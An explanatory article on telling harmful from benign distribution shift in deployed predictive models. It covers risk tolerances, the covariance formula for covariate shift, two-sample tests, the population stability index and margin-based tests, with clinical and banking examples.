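# Telling harmful distribution shift from benign changes in a deployed model's inputs

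## What makes a change in the data harmful or benign?

Developers build a predictive model from past cases, the source data, which pair inputs (a patient's blood tests, say) with the outcomes that followed. They fit the model to some of these cases and check its predictions on the rest. Once in use, the model is applied to new cases, the target data, which may not resemble the old ones. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* describes how new clinical protocols, the seasons, people's behaviour and errors all alter health care data over time. Distribution shift means that the data in use follow a different distribution from the data in development. A monitor is a procedure that checks the incoming data for trouble and raises an alarm.

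The most direct check is to compare each prediction with the actual outcome, but outcomes often arrive late or never. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) monitored a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, so the hospital may wait two weeks to learn whether a prediction was right. A lender may wait years for a default, and never learns how the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, name credit scoring and medical diagnosis as tasks with this problem. Practitioners therefore commonly monitor the inputs, which are available immediately. But detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution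 Shift*.

### Risk and tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, define harm by what happens to the model's errors. Later work uses the same definition, for instance Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. It starts from a loss, a number that scores one prediction against the true outcome. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model on a distribution is its expected loss there, which for this simple loss is just the error rate. The user then decides in advance on a tolerance ε, the increase in risk over the source level that is still acceptable. A shift is harmful if

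R(target) > R(source) + ε

and benign otherwise. Take a model that errs on 10% of source cases, and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The shift becomes harmful once the error on the target data passes 15%. Shifts that lower the risk count as benign. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a relative tolerance (a tenth more errors than before) or a fixed limit (accuracy below 80%).

This definition uses a model, a loss and a tolerance, but not the size of the change in the inputs. A different choice of any of the three can change whether the same shift counts as harmful or benign.

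The user's tolerance for accuracy loss is the easiest factor to overlook. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) compared shift detectors for a family of pretrained models that make predictions from tabular data. They sorted 14 datasets into seven benign shifts and seven harmful ones, setting the border at an accuracy loss of about 4.8 points. Three of the benign shifts lowered accuracy by 3.1, 4.4 and 4.5 points, so a user with a tolerance of 3 points would call all three harmful. The border came from a statistical bound for samples of 1,280 cases, so it reflects the sample size rather than the loss a user would accept.

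Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, use "harmful" more loosely, for a change of inputs that "may weaken" the model's ability to generalize. Ginsberg (2023), in the thesis *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, makes this precise by requiring that two or more models exist that all do well on the source data but contradict each other more often on the target data than on the source data. This definition does not consider the deployed model's error on the target data. If the deployed model is right wherever the others are wrong, the shift is harmful in Ginsberg's sense but benign in that of Podkopaev and Ramdas. A test can therefore correctly detect "harmful covariate shift" under Ginsberg's definition when the deployed model's error has not changed.

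### Three kinds of shift

Researchers usually sort shifts by which part of the data changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but how outcomes depend on inputs does not. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes a prostate cancer model trained on scans of mostly younger men, then used in a clinic whose patients have a different spread of ages and so prostates of different size and appearance. In label shift, the frequencies of the outcomes change but the inputs typical of each outcome do not. For example, influenza becomes more common in winter, but patients who have it show the same symptoms as before. In concept shift, how outcomes depend on inputs changes, with or without a change in the inputs. Castro and colleagues give the example of two health centres that use different grading scales and so would label the same image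 differently.

Real changes rarely fit these categories neatly. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that a disease becomes more common during an epidemic, but mutations and partly effective vaccines can also change its symptoms, in which case the change is neither a covariate shift nor a label shift. The clinical literature also disagrees on the terms. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes using "covariate shift" for any change in the inputs, whether or not their relation to the outcome stays the same. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes the effect of COVID-19 on models of hospital occupancy as concept drift, although part of that effect, a move towards higher-risk patients, looks like a change in the inputs.

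The kind of shift matters little for deciding when to raise an alarm, because it does not determine whether the shift is harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrate this with two simulated examples.

The first is a benign covariate shift. Each case is a point in a unit square. Its outcome is 1 if the squared distance from the lower left corner, plus a little random noise, is at least 1/4, so the border between the classes is a quarter circle of radius 1/2. The source points are spread evenly over the square, while the target points are concentrated near that corner (each coordinate follows a Beta(1,2) distribution, whose density falls linearly to zero at 1). The inputs have changed but the border has not, so a model that has learned it still separates the classes well.

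The second is a benign label shift. Each of the two classes is normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction, and their centres are at −2 and +2 on the horizontal axis. Class 1 makes up 70% of the source data and 30% of the target data. The classes barely overlap, so the same boundary between them classifies the source and target data almost equally well.

The error rates calculated from these distributions are a little less reassuring than the word "benign" suggests. Under the label shift, the best possible model for the source data errs on 2.1% of source cases and 3.0% of target cases. Under the covariate shift, if 0.01 is the variance of the noise, the lowest possible error rate rises from 6.3% to 11.3%. That increase is right at the limit of the 5-point tolerance that Podkopaev and Ramdas use in other simulations. The noise makes outcomes near the quarter circle hard to predict,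 and more points lie there in the target data than in the source data. Retraining would not help, because no model can predict the noise.

For label shift the arithmetic is simple enough to write down. Let e₁ be the share of class 1 cases that the model gets wrong, e₀ the same share for class 0, and p the proportion of class 1 in the data. Then

risk = p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₀

Label shift changes p but not e₁ or e₀, so the risk changes by the change in p times (e₁ − e₀). In the example of well-separated clouds, e₁ is 1.3% and e₀ is 3.7%, so even a 40-point change in p changes the risk by less than one point.

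The same formula shows why label shift can lower the risk, as Podkopaev and Ramdas observe. In a further simulation, they move the centres of the clouds to −1 and +1, so that the classes overlap heavily, and make class 1 a quarter of the source data. The best model for this mixture favours class 0, misclassifying 33% of class 1 cases but only 6% of class 0 cases. Its error on the source data is 12.7%. The error doubles to 26% if class 1 grows to 75% of the cases, and falls to 8.7% if class 1 shrinks to 10%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the shift becomes harmful when class 1 reaches about 44%. If class 1 had been the majority in the source data, an increase in its share would have lowered the error and a decrease would have raised it.

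The choice of loss can also change whether a shift counts as harmful. Suppose class 1 is patients who die, and the hospital cares only about deaths the model fails to predict. In the example with well-separated clouds, the shift raises the ordinary error rate but lowers missed deaths from 0.9% to 0.4% of all cases, only because fewer patients die.

Covariate shift can do harm, depending on the model. In another simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, half the points lie near the centre of a circle (class 0) and half lie near its rim (class 1). The source data include only the right-hand third of the rim. A logistic regression, which can only draw a straight line between the classes, separates this third from the centre with high accuracy. The target data include the whole rim, most of which lies on the wrong side of that line. A model that classified points by their distance from the centre would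 lose no accuracy.

Concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes that the model learned, can reduce the model's error. Suppose a model always predicts survival for a group of patients, 10% of whom die. If a better treatment halves the deaths, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, and the model's error in this group falls from 10% to 5%.

### False alarms and benign-shift alarms

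Most input monitors use a two-sample test, which checks whether a sample of source data and a sample of target data could come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that they do. The test computes a number that measures how far apart the samples are, and rejects the null hypothesis when this number passes a threshold. The user sets the threshold by choosing a significance level, the highest acceptable probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis. One general way to find the threshold is to pool the two samples, split them again at random many times, and see how large the number becomes by chance. Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm when the difference it looks for is present, and it depends on the size of the difference and the amount of data. Ginsberg gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. With 100 tosses and a significance level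 of 5%, a test for fairness detects the bias in only 46% of trials.

A test that detects any difference in the data can raise alarms about changes that barely affect the model. Ginsberg trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, then blacked out a 5 × 5 pixel square in each corner of the images. Accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98.1%, presumably because the digits sit in the middle. Yet a two-sample test that used only the average brightness of each image, with ten images from each set, detected the change 98% of the time. The test was right that the images had changed, but nearly all of its alarms would be useless to someone who wants to know whether the network still reads digits.

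The false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed. The benign-shift alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when the data have changed but the risk has not risen beyond the tolerance. The significance level of a two-sample test limits only the false alarm rate. The test's null hypothesis is false under a benign shift, so an alarm is a correct rejection and counts towards the test's power. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test the null hypothesis that the risk has not risen beyond the tolerance. This hypothesis is true for both unchanged data and benign shifts, so their test keeps both rates low, but it needs true outcomes.

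A detector can raise alarms far more often on benign shifts than on unchanged data. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues set 15 existing detectors to raise an alarm on 5% of unchanged batches, then tested them on benign shifts. One shift, in the income-prediction dataset Adult, raised the model's accuracy by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm in essentially every trial.

Published results often give only the false alarm rate on unchanged data, or don't distinguish it from the alarm rate on benign shifts. Ginsberg's main comparison, for example, reports power at a 5% significance level on three datasets where performance falls, but not the alarm rate on benign shifts. In the hospital study, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues test a benign shift, but they use "false positive rate" both for alarms on unchanged data, which they use to set the threshold, and for alarms on harmlessly shifted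 data. They list six earlier methods and credit none with a guarantee against alarms on benign shifts.

A model may or may not be harmed, whether or not its inputs change. Both cases with changed inputs come from the hospital study. The lower right cell shows harm without a change in the inputs, which comparing inputs cannot reveal.

| | Risk stays within the tolerance | Risk rises beyond the tolerance |
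|---|---|---|
| **Inputs change** | A mortality model built on admissions before 2018 meets the patients of later years, with little or no loss of performance (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues) | A mortality model built on patients aged 18 to 52 meets a growing share of other age groups, and performance drops clearly (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues) |
| **Inputs stay the same** | A better treatment halves the deaths in a group for which the model predicts survival | A hospital adopts a new grading scale, and the same scans now receive different labels |

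## Why can large input changes leave accuracy intact while small ones damage it?

A model's error rate varies across kinds of input. For example, it may be accurate for outpatients and inaccurate for patients in intensive care. Its overall error rate is the average of these rates, weighted by how common each kind of input is. Replacing many easy cases with equally easy ones doesn't change this average, but replacing even a few with hard ones raises it.

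### The covariance formula

Let r(x) be the model's expected loss at input x, which for the simple loss is the probability of a wrong prediction there. Let w(x) be the ratio of the target density to the source density at x, so that an input with w = 2 is twice as common in the target data as in the source data. Under covariate shift r stays the same, because neither the model nor the relation of outcome to input has changed. The target risk is then a reweighted average over the source data:

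R(target) = E[w·r]

where E is the average over source inputs. This is a standard identity. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, use it to study people who change their own data in response to a model, such as loan applicants who spend their savings on paying down a debt that the lender's model penalizes.

The average of w over the source data is 1, because the target density has to add up to 1. The source risk E[r] therefore equals E[w]·E[r], and subtracting it gives

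R(target) − R(source) = E[w·r] − E[w]·E[r] = Cov(w, r)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that become more common are, on the whole, those on which the model errs more than average. If the model errs less than average on them, the covariance is negative and the risk falls. If r is the same for all inputs, the covariance is zero for every w.

A covariance is also the product of three numbers: the standard deviation of w, the standard deviation of r, and the correlation between them. The standard deviation of w measures how much the inputs have changed, and the standard deviation of r measures how unevenly the model's errors are spread across inputs. The correlation measures how strongly the change favours the hard inputs. A monitor that only compares inputs can estimate how much w varies, but it can't estimate the other two numbers because it has no data on r.

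### Three patient groups

Suppose a model serves three groups of patients, with error rates of 5%, 5% and 30%. The table gives each group's share of the source data and its share after each of two covariate shifts. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares, which is the proportion of the population that has moved from one group to another.

| | Error rate | Source data | Larger shift | Smaller shift |
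|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| **Group 2** | 5% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| **Group 3** | 30% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Risk** | | 7.5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| **Total variation distance from source** | | | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The larger shift moves 30% of the population between two groups on which the model does equally well. The correlation between w and r is zero, and the risk does not change. The smaller shift moves a third as many patients, all into the group with the high error rate. The correlation is above 0.99, and the risk rises by 2.5 points. For a user who tolerates a rise of 2 points, only the smaller shift is harmful, but a two-sample test on the group shares would need several times as many patients to detect it.

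### What the size of a shift can tell

The size of a shift does limit the damage. Two inequalities hold under covariate shift:

|change in risk| ≤ total variation × (largest r − smallest r)

|change in risk| ≤ √χ² × standard deviation of r

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (w − 1)² over the source data, so its square root is the standard deviation of w. The second inequality then follows from the covariance formula, since a correlation cannot exceed 1. *Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* (Katsoulakis, Rey-Bellet and Wang, 2016) lists this inequality among the classical results, along with a version of the first inequality that replaces the function's range with twice its largest absolute value. Subtracting the midpoint of r leaves the change in risk the same and turns that version into the one above.

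In the example, r has a range of 25 points and a standard deviation of 7.5 points. For the larger shift, the first inequality limits the change in risk to 7.5 points and the chi-squared inequality limits it to 4.8. For the smaller shift, both limits are 2.5 points, which equals the actual change. A user with a tolerance of 5 points could conclude from the chi-squared limit that both shifts are benign, without any outcomes from the target data. With a tolerance of 2 points, neither limit can show that either shift is benign, and both limits are higher for the larger shift, which does no harm.

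Better inequalities would not solve this, because some shift of the given size reaches the limit. De Bock (2026), in *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence*, worked out the lowest average that any distribution within a given distance can produce. Applying this result to the loss with its sign reversed gives the highest possible risk. For total variation, the worst case moves probability from the inputs with the lowest loss to the input with the highest. At a distance of 0.3, group 3 could grow to 40% of the patients, for a risk of 15%, or vanish (shares of 0.8, 0.2 and 0), for a risk of 5%. Any risk in between is also possible at that distance. In this example, only a distance above 0.6 would guarantee a higher risk, because group 3 would then have to make up most of the population.

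The limits also assume that the user knows how r varies. A user who knows only that the overall error rate is 7.5% must allow for a standard deviation of up to 26 points, since the model might always be wrong on 7.5% of inputs and always right on the rest. The limits also become nearly useless with many input variables, as Katsoulakis and colleagues show for inequalities of this kind. If each of 100 independent measurements has a chi-squared divergence of only 0.05, their joint divergence is about 130. Even if the standard deviation of r is 7.5 points, the limit on the change in risk is then 86 points.

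### When the errors themselves change

Concept shift changes r. Write r_S for the expected loss at each input under the source relation of outcome to input, and r_T for the same under the target relation. The change in risk then has a second term:

R(target) − R(source) = Cov(w, r_S) + average of (r_T − r_S) over the target data

If the error rate in group 1 rises from 5% to 15% while the shares stay the same, the risk rises from 7.5% to 12.5%, even though the distance between the input distributions is zero. The same deterioration adds only 2 points when combined with the larger shift in the table, which leaves a fifth of the patients in group 1. The two terms can also cancel if the relation changes for the worse while the population shifts toward easier cases.

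The formula requires every target input to be possible in the source data. For an input that is not, w is infinite and the source data provide no direct information about r. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) addresses this with an intermediate distribution concentrated on inputs that are common in both datasets. It splits the change in risk into the effect of moving from the source inputs to the shared ones, the effect of the changed relation on the shared inputs, and the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the target ones.

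A model that predicts whether a person has a job reaches 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. If most of the loss arises because Maryland has more of the people for whom the model was already less accurate, giving such people more weight in training may help. If most of it arises because people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of employment in the two states, the model needs new labels or new variables. If much of it comes from kinds of people who were rare in West Virginia, a survey in Maryland could target them. Dividing the loss this way requires some outcomes from the target data, so the method explains a loss of accuracy after someone has measured it.

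### Corrupted images and built-in invariance

In 2022, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small convolutional network on clean MNIST digits and then tested it on MNIST-C, which contains the same digits with corruptions such as motion blur or a zigzag line drawn across them. They tracked its errors with a sequential test that uses the true labels, looking for a 10% increase in the error rate. Over 50 runs per corruption, only translation, which moves the digit within the frame, was consistently harmful, though to the human eye it is arguably the mildest of the corruptions.

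A similar experiment used CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted colour photographs, with three levels of fog. The model gave a set of candidate labels for each image, and the loss was 1 if the set left out the right label. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful. Tuning the model to give larger sets reduced the harm from fog.

These results show that visible change is a poor guide to harm, but they are weaker evidence about statistical measures of a shift's size. Moving a thin pen stroke by a few pixels changes most of the pixels it touches, so a translation that looks slight can change the pixel values a lot. A corruption that triggered no alarm may also have increased the error by less than the test was set to detect. Since corrupted digits almost never occur in clean training data, the damage falls under the third part of Cai and colleagues' decomposition,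 where the source data give no direct estimate of r.

How the model behaves on such inputs depends on how its developers built and trained it. If a transformation of the input changes neither the model's prediction nor the true outcome, r has the same value before and after. A shift that only applies this transformation therefore cannot change the risk, even if it produces inputs absent from the training data. Ginsberg and colleagues name several ways to build in such invariance. Some architectures provide it. Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position in an image, and a DeepSets network gives the same output for a set of items in any order. Developers can also encourage invariance through training. In data augmentation, they add altered copies of the training cases (shifted, rotated, darkened) with the original labels. In domain adaptation, they train the model to handle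 data from the new setting.

Both conditions matter. A digit reader that ignored rotation would confuse 6 with 9. Designs meant to produce invariance also don't always succeed. The network that failed on translated digits was convolutional. It probably failed because moving a digit also moves the pattern of filter responses, and later layers can still depend on where that pattern lies. Mu and Gilmer, who compiled MNIST-C, had observed the same failure in convolutional networks trained without augmentation. Cai and colleagues found that DANN, a popular domain adaptation method, did no better than ordinary training on satellite images from different times and places.

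### Drift in chest X-rays

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a large natural shift, the arrival of COVID-19. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 in a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and a neural network used to detect 14 findings such as pneumonia. A two-sample test on the images and the network's outputs detected the change during the first wave, though with a delay. The network's performance, measured by AUROC averaged over the findings, stayed "relatively stable". AUROC is the probability that the network ranks a random patient with a finding above a random patient without it.

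They also created shifts by adding extra patients of one kind to samples of 4,000 images. The AUROC barely changed in most of these, although in one case a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the two-sample test. When they added patients from a particular hospital site, every score, averaged over the findings, changed by less than 3%. Scores for individual findings changed more, so the average hid some of the change.

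The stable AUROC does not prove that the pandemic was benign for this model. The AUROC compares patients who have a finding with patients who do not, so it stays the same under a pure label shift, even one that raises the error rate. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so overlooking it did not lower the AUROC. The reference labels came from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such programs too.

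A check can also miss a harmful shift if it samples a fixed number of people from each group. A hospital whose patients are 90% men checks 90 men and 10 women each month, and finds 7 wrong alerts among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% overall. If its patients become 90% women and it keeps these quotas, the check still gives 9%, while the true rate is about 19%. The quotas hold the group weights at their source values, which removes the covariance term from the measurement.

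Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed a change that had to be harmless. They used two public chest X-ray networks, each of which turns an image into a representation of 1,024 numbers and computes 18 outputs from it in a final linear step. Most directions in the representation space have no effect on the outputs. Moving the representations of 2,000 images along such a direction left all 18 outputs the same to 13 decimal places, yet a two-sample test on the representations detected a shift in all six trials.

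Such a change might not arise from any real image, so they also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and lower contrast. The test on the representations raised an alarm in 97% of cases. But the size of the test's signal predicted the increase in the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) no better than guessing the average increase. In a typical case, about 87% of the change in the representation, measured by squared length, lay in directions that could not affect the five outputs they studied.

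The two networks were weak on these X-rays, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set. They kept both networks but narrowed their claims. To check whether the findings depended on this type of network, they repeated the work with two networks of other designs, which had AUROCs of about 0.77. The test again detected every harmless change. They also tried the reverse in these two networks, making the smallest change to the representation that would add a constant to the five outputs. The larger constants worsened the Brier score, but the test on the representations detected no change in any of the six trials.

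## Why do drift alarms multiply on large data streams?

Two-sample tests become more sensitive as the samples grow. A test is consistent if its probability of detecting any fixed difference approaches 1 as the data accumulate. Statisticians usually want this property, but in a monitor it means every real change eventually triggers an alarm, including changes too small to matter.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a common monitor for single numeric features, shows how quickly this happens. For each value of the feature, it takes the share of source cases at or below that value and the same share of target cases. Its statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. With n source cases and m target cases, it rejects at the 5% level if

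D > 1.358 × √(1/n + 1/m)

The threshold falls from 0.061 with 1,000 cases on each side to 0.0019 with a million on each side, where a gap of 0.2 percentage points is enough to trigger an alarm.

Such a gap is statistically significant, meaning it would rarely arise by chance if nothing had changed. It is practically significant only if it is large enough to matter. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed, measures only statistical significance, and it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap.

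Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the example of a bank that builds a model of loan defaults on 100,000 customers, half of them men. Of 100,000 later customers, 50.5% are men. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, low enough to reject the hypothesis of no change at any usual level. This treats the original 50% as exact. If it is also an estimate from 100,000 customers, the p-value is about 2.5%, which still raises an alarm at the 5% level. Yet if only the share of men has changed, the model's error rate cannot have risen by more than half a percentage point, even if the model is always right about women and always wrong about men.

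Large samples are normal in banking. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that a bank may compute millions of default scores a month, and they think this is why practitioners seldom use classical statistical tests to detect drift.

Liu and Gandy (2026) point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that, in practice, a test of exact equality will always reject if the sample is large enough. Most of the resulting alarms are for benign shifts, and the significance level does not limit how many of these occur.

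### Testing hundreds of features

Many monitors test each feature separately. If K features are independent and unchanged, and each test has a false alarm rate of α, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^K. At α = 5%, this is 51% for 14 features and 99.4% for 100. At the same rate, a monitor testing 200 unchanged features produces an average of ten false alarms every time it runs.

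The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of features, which keeps the probability of any false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false alarms among all alarms. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) recommends this procedure for monitoring many features.

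The Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections do little to reduce alarms about small real changes. With 200 features and a million cases in each sample, Bonferroni raises the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold only from 0.0019 to 0.0030. Benjamini-Hochberg counts an alarm about a tiny but real change as correct, so it is not designed to suppress such alarms.

### Using less data

The simplest remedy is to test a random subsample of fixed size. If a team draws 1,000 cases from each side, the threshold stays at 0.061 however large the stream becomes.

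Testing only a subsample discards statistical power without setting a clear limit on acceptable change. Suppose a category grows from 50% to 55% of cases. A standard test comparing the two shares, with 1,000 cases on each side, detects the change in about 61% of subsamples. Two engineers who draw different subsamples from the same day's data can easily reach opposite conclusions. With the full million cases, the team could measure the change to within a fraction of a percentage point and then decide whether a five-point change matters.

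### The population stability index

Another remedy is to set the alarm by the size of the change and ignore the p-value. Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI). The user sorts a feature into k bins, such as income bands, and computes the share of source cases qⱼ and the share of target cases pⱼ in each bin j. Then

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

where the sum runs over the bins. The two factors always have the same sign, so every change in a share adds to the total. The move from 50% to 50.5% men gives a PSI of only 0.0001.

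Du Pisanie and colleagues attribute the usual PSI cut-offs to Lewis's 1994 textbook on credit scoring. Under these cut-offs, a PSI below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, one from 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial change. Others, including *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, set the upper cut-off at 0.2, which makes a PSI of 0.22 a significant change rather than a small one. Ba notes that the cut-offs have no basis in the statistical behaviour of the index.

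The PSI depends on the sample size and the number of bins. Even if nothing has changed, it averages about (k − 1) × (1/n + 1/m) for k bins and samples of n and m cases, because random samples never match exactly. With ten bins and 100 cases in each sample, the average is 0.18, and about 83% of unchanged samples exceed 0.1 and about 19% exceed 0.25. With 20 bins the average is 0.38, so a typical unchanged sample exceeds 0.25 and counts as a substantial change.

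Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, observed this effect in a simulation using the income dataset Adult. Each day for 30 days, the monitor received a random batch from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. With ten bins and a cut-off of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 and on 29 days with batches of 100. It averaged fewer than two alarm days with batches of 200 and had none with batches of 300 or more. In theory, batches of 100 should produce about seven alarm days if the bins are evenly filled and any of the 14 features can trigger the alarm. The excess probably comes from rare values in some columns, which leave bins nearly empty and make the logarithm in the PSI formula very large.

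A statistical threshold can replace the conventional cut-offs. Yurdakul and Naranjo proved that, if nothing has changed, the PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten bins, the 5% threshold is 0.34 with 100 cases on each side, 0.034 with 1,000, and 0.00003 with a million. With samples that large, tiny changes trigger alarms, which is the problem the PSI was meant to avoid.

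The correction also has to account for sampling error in the source data. Ba calculates that treating the source shares as exact, when both samples are the same size, raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 31.5% for a feature with five categories. The p-value of 0.15% in the banking example was calculated with the same simplification.

On a large stream, the conventional cut-offs work better than the statistical threshold because random error no longer affects them, and they only limit how much change is acceptable. But that limit depends on the bins, because the PSI is zero when all cases are put in one bin and infinite when a bin is empty in only one sample.

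Du Pisanie and colleagues propose a different measure of the size of a change. For each bin, they divide the change in share by √(qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)), the standard deviation of membership in that bin, then average over the bins, weighting each by its source share. They suggest a limit of 0.1, based on simulated examples. Ba recommends reporting the estimated size of the change, with its confidence interval, next to any p-value, but grades the sizes by another rule of thumb (below 0.01 is negligible, above 0.20 is large).

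### Tests that include a margin

A more careful approach puts the acceptable difference into the null hypothesis. If d is the distance between two distributions and Δ is the acceptable margin, a relevant-difference test has the null hypothesis d ≤ Δ and raises an alarm only if the data show that d exceeds Δ. *Practically significant differences between conditional distribution functions* (Dette, Möllenhoff and Wied, 2025) develops such a test for the distribution of an outcome given certain characteristics, such as income given education. The test estimates the squared distance between the two samples' distributions and rejects the null hypothesis if the estimate exceeds Δ² by more than about 1.75 times a measure of noise. To measure the noise, it recomputes the distance on growing portions of the data and records how much the distance fluctuates.

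Dette and colleagues prove that, as the samples grow, the probability of rejection approaches 0 if the distance is below the margin, the significance level if it equals the margin, and 1 if it is above. *PROTEST* (2024) similarly extends the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test by adding a tolerance to its comparison of two distribution functions.

The user still has to choose the margin. In a study of German incomes between 2013 and 2020, Dette and colleagues set it to the distance that would have arisen if all incomes had risen exactly as much as consumer prices. A team that monitors 200 features of a hospital model has no such benchmark for most of them.

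An equivalence test reverses the usual hypotheses, so its null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as the margin Δ. Rejecting it shows that the distributions are close. Drug regulators need this kind of evidence when a manufacturer claims that a cheaper drug works like an existing one, since a failure to find a difference may only mean that the study was too small. The simplest version runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above +Δ and the other to rule out one below −Δ. Liu and Gandy extend the idea from averages to whole distributions. One of their tests uses a normal approximation and produces too many false findings of equivalence when the margin is small. The other resamples the data to set its threshold, which controls the error rate but gives the test somewhat less power.

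The table compares the approaches for a category that makes up about half the cases. It uses a margin of 3 percentage points and a significance level of 5%. The entries are observed differences between the source and target shares, in percentage points.

| Cases on each side | Test of exact equality: alarm above | Relevant-difference test: alarm above | Equivalence test: declares the shares close below |
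|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 4.4 | 6.7 | never |
| **10,000** | 1.4 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| **100,000** | 0.44 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| **1,000,000** | 0.14 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

With 1,000 cases, an observed difference of 5 points is too small for the relevant-difference test to raise an alarm, and the equivalence test can't show that the shares are close, whatever the observed difference. A monitor built on the relevant-difference test raises an alarm only when there is evidence of a large change, while one built on the equivalence test would keep warning until there is evidence that the change is small. The equivalence test therefore suits a user for whom a missed problem is worse than an unnecessary inspection. With a million cases, the choice hardly matters because both tests are conclusive for nearly every difference.

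### Kamulete's test for adverse shifts

All the tests above respond to changes in either direction. Kamulete (2022), in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, proposed a test that responds only if the target data look worse than the source data. It has four steps:

1. The user chooses an outlier score, a function that gives higher numbers to more worrying cases. It can measure how unusual a case's inputs are, or stand in for the model's performance, for example by measuring how uncertain the prediction is.
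2. The user computes the score for the target cases and for source cases that played no part in fitting the score. (Cases used in the fitting would look too ordinary.)
3. Each source score then serves as a threshold. The contamination rate at a threshold is the share of target cases that score at least as high. The test multiplies this rate by the squared share of source cases below the threshold, so that high thresholds count most, and averages the products. The result is a weighted version of the AUROC, with the target cases in the role of the patients who have a finding.
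4. The test sets its threshold by pooling and reshuffling the two samples many times. An average above 95% of the reshuffled values triggers an alarm.

If the scores follow the same distribution in both datasets, the statistic averages 1/12, or 0.083. If every target case scores higher than every source case, the statistic is 1/3. If the target scores are lower than the source scores, the statistic falls and triggers no alarm. This is an advantage over a test of equality, which would also flag a population that has become more ordinary.

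On a large stream, the test can raise an alarm over a very small shift, despite the word "non-negligible" in the title. Kamulete intends the null hypothesis to mean that the target data are not substantively worse, but the reshuffling in the last step simulates data with no difference at all, so the calculation includes no margin. With 1,000 cases each in the source and target data, the alarm threshold for the statistic is about 0.090. For the statistic's expected value to reach that threshold, cases more extreme than anything in the source data would have to make up 2.8% of the target data. With a million cases in each, the threshold is about 0.0836, and such cases would have to make up only 0.09%.

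What counts as worse also depends on the score. Suppose the score ranks the three patient groups, which have error rates of 5%, 5% and 30%, by how rare they were in the source data. With ties broken at random, the larger, harmless shift raises the expected statistic from 0.083 to 0.117, while the smaller shift, which adds 2.5 points to the risk, raises it only to 0.105. If the score were each group's true error rate, the harmless shift would leave the statistic at 0.083 and the harmful one would raise it to 0.106. But without outcomes from similar cases, the user doesn't know the error rates and has to rely on a substitute such as the model's own uncertainty.

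Kamulete tried the method on simulated shifts and 62 real datasets, and presents it as a robust measure for monitoring. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that the method is designed to run once, while their own test of the risk allows continuous monitoring.

### What more data can and cannot fix

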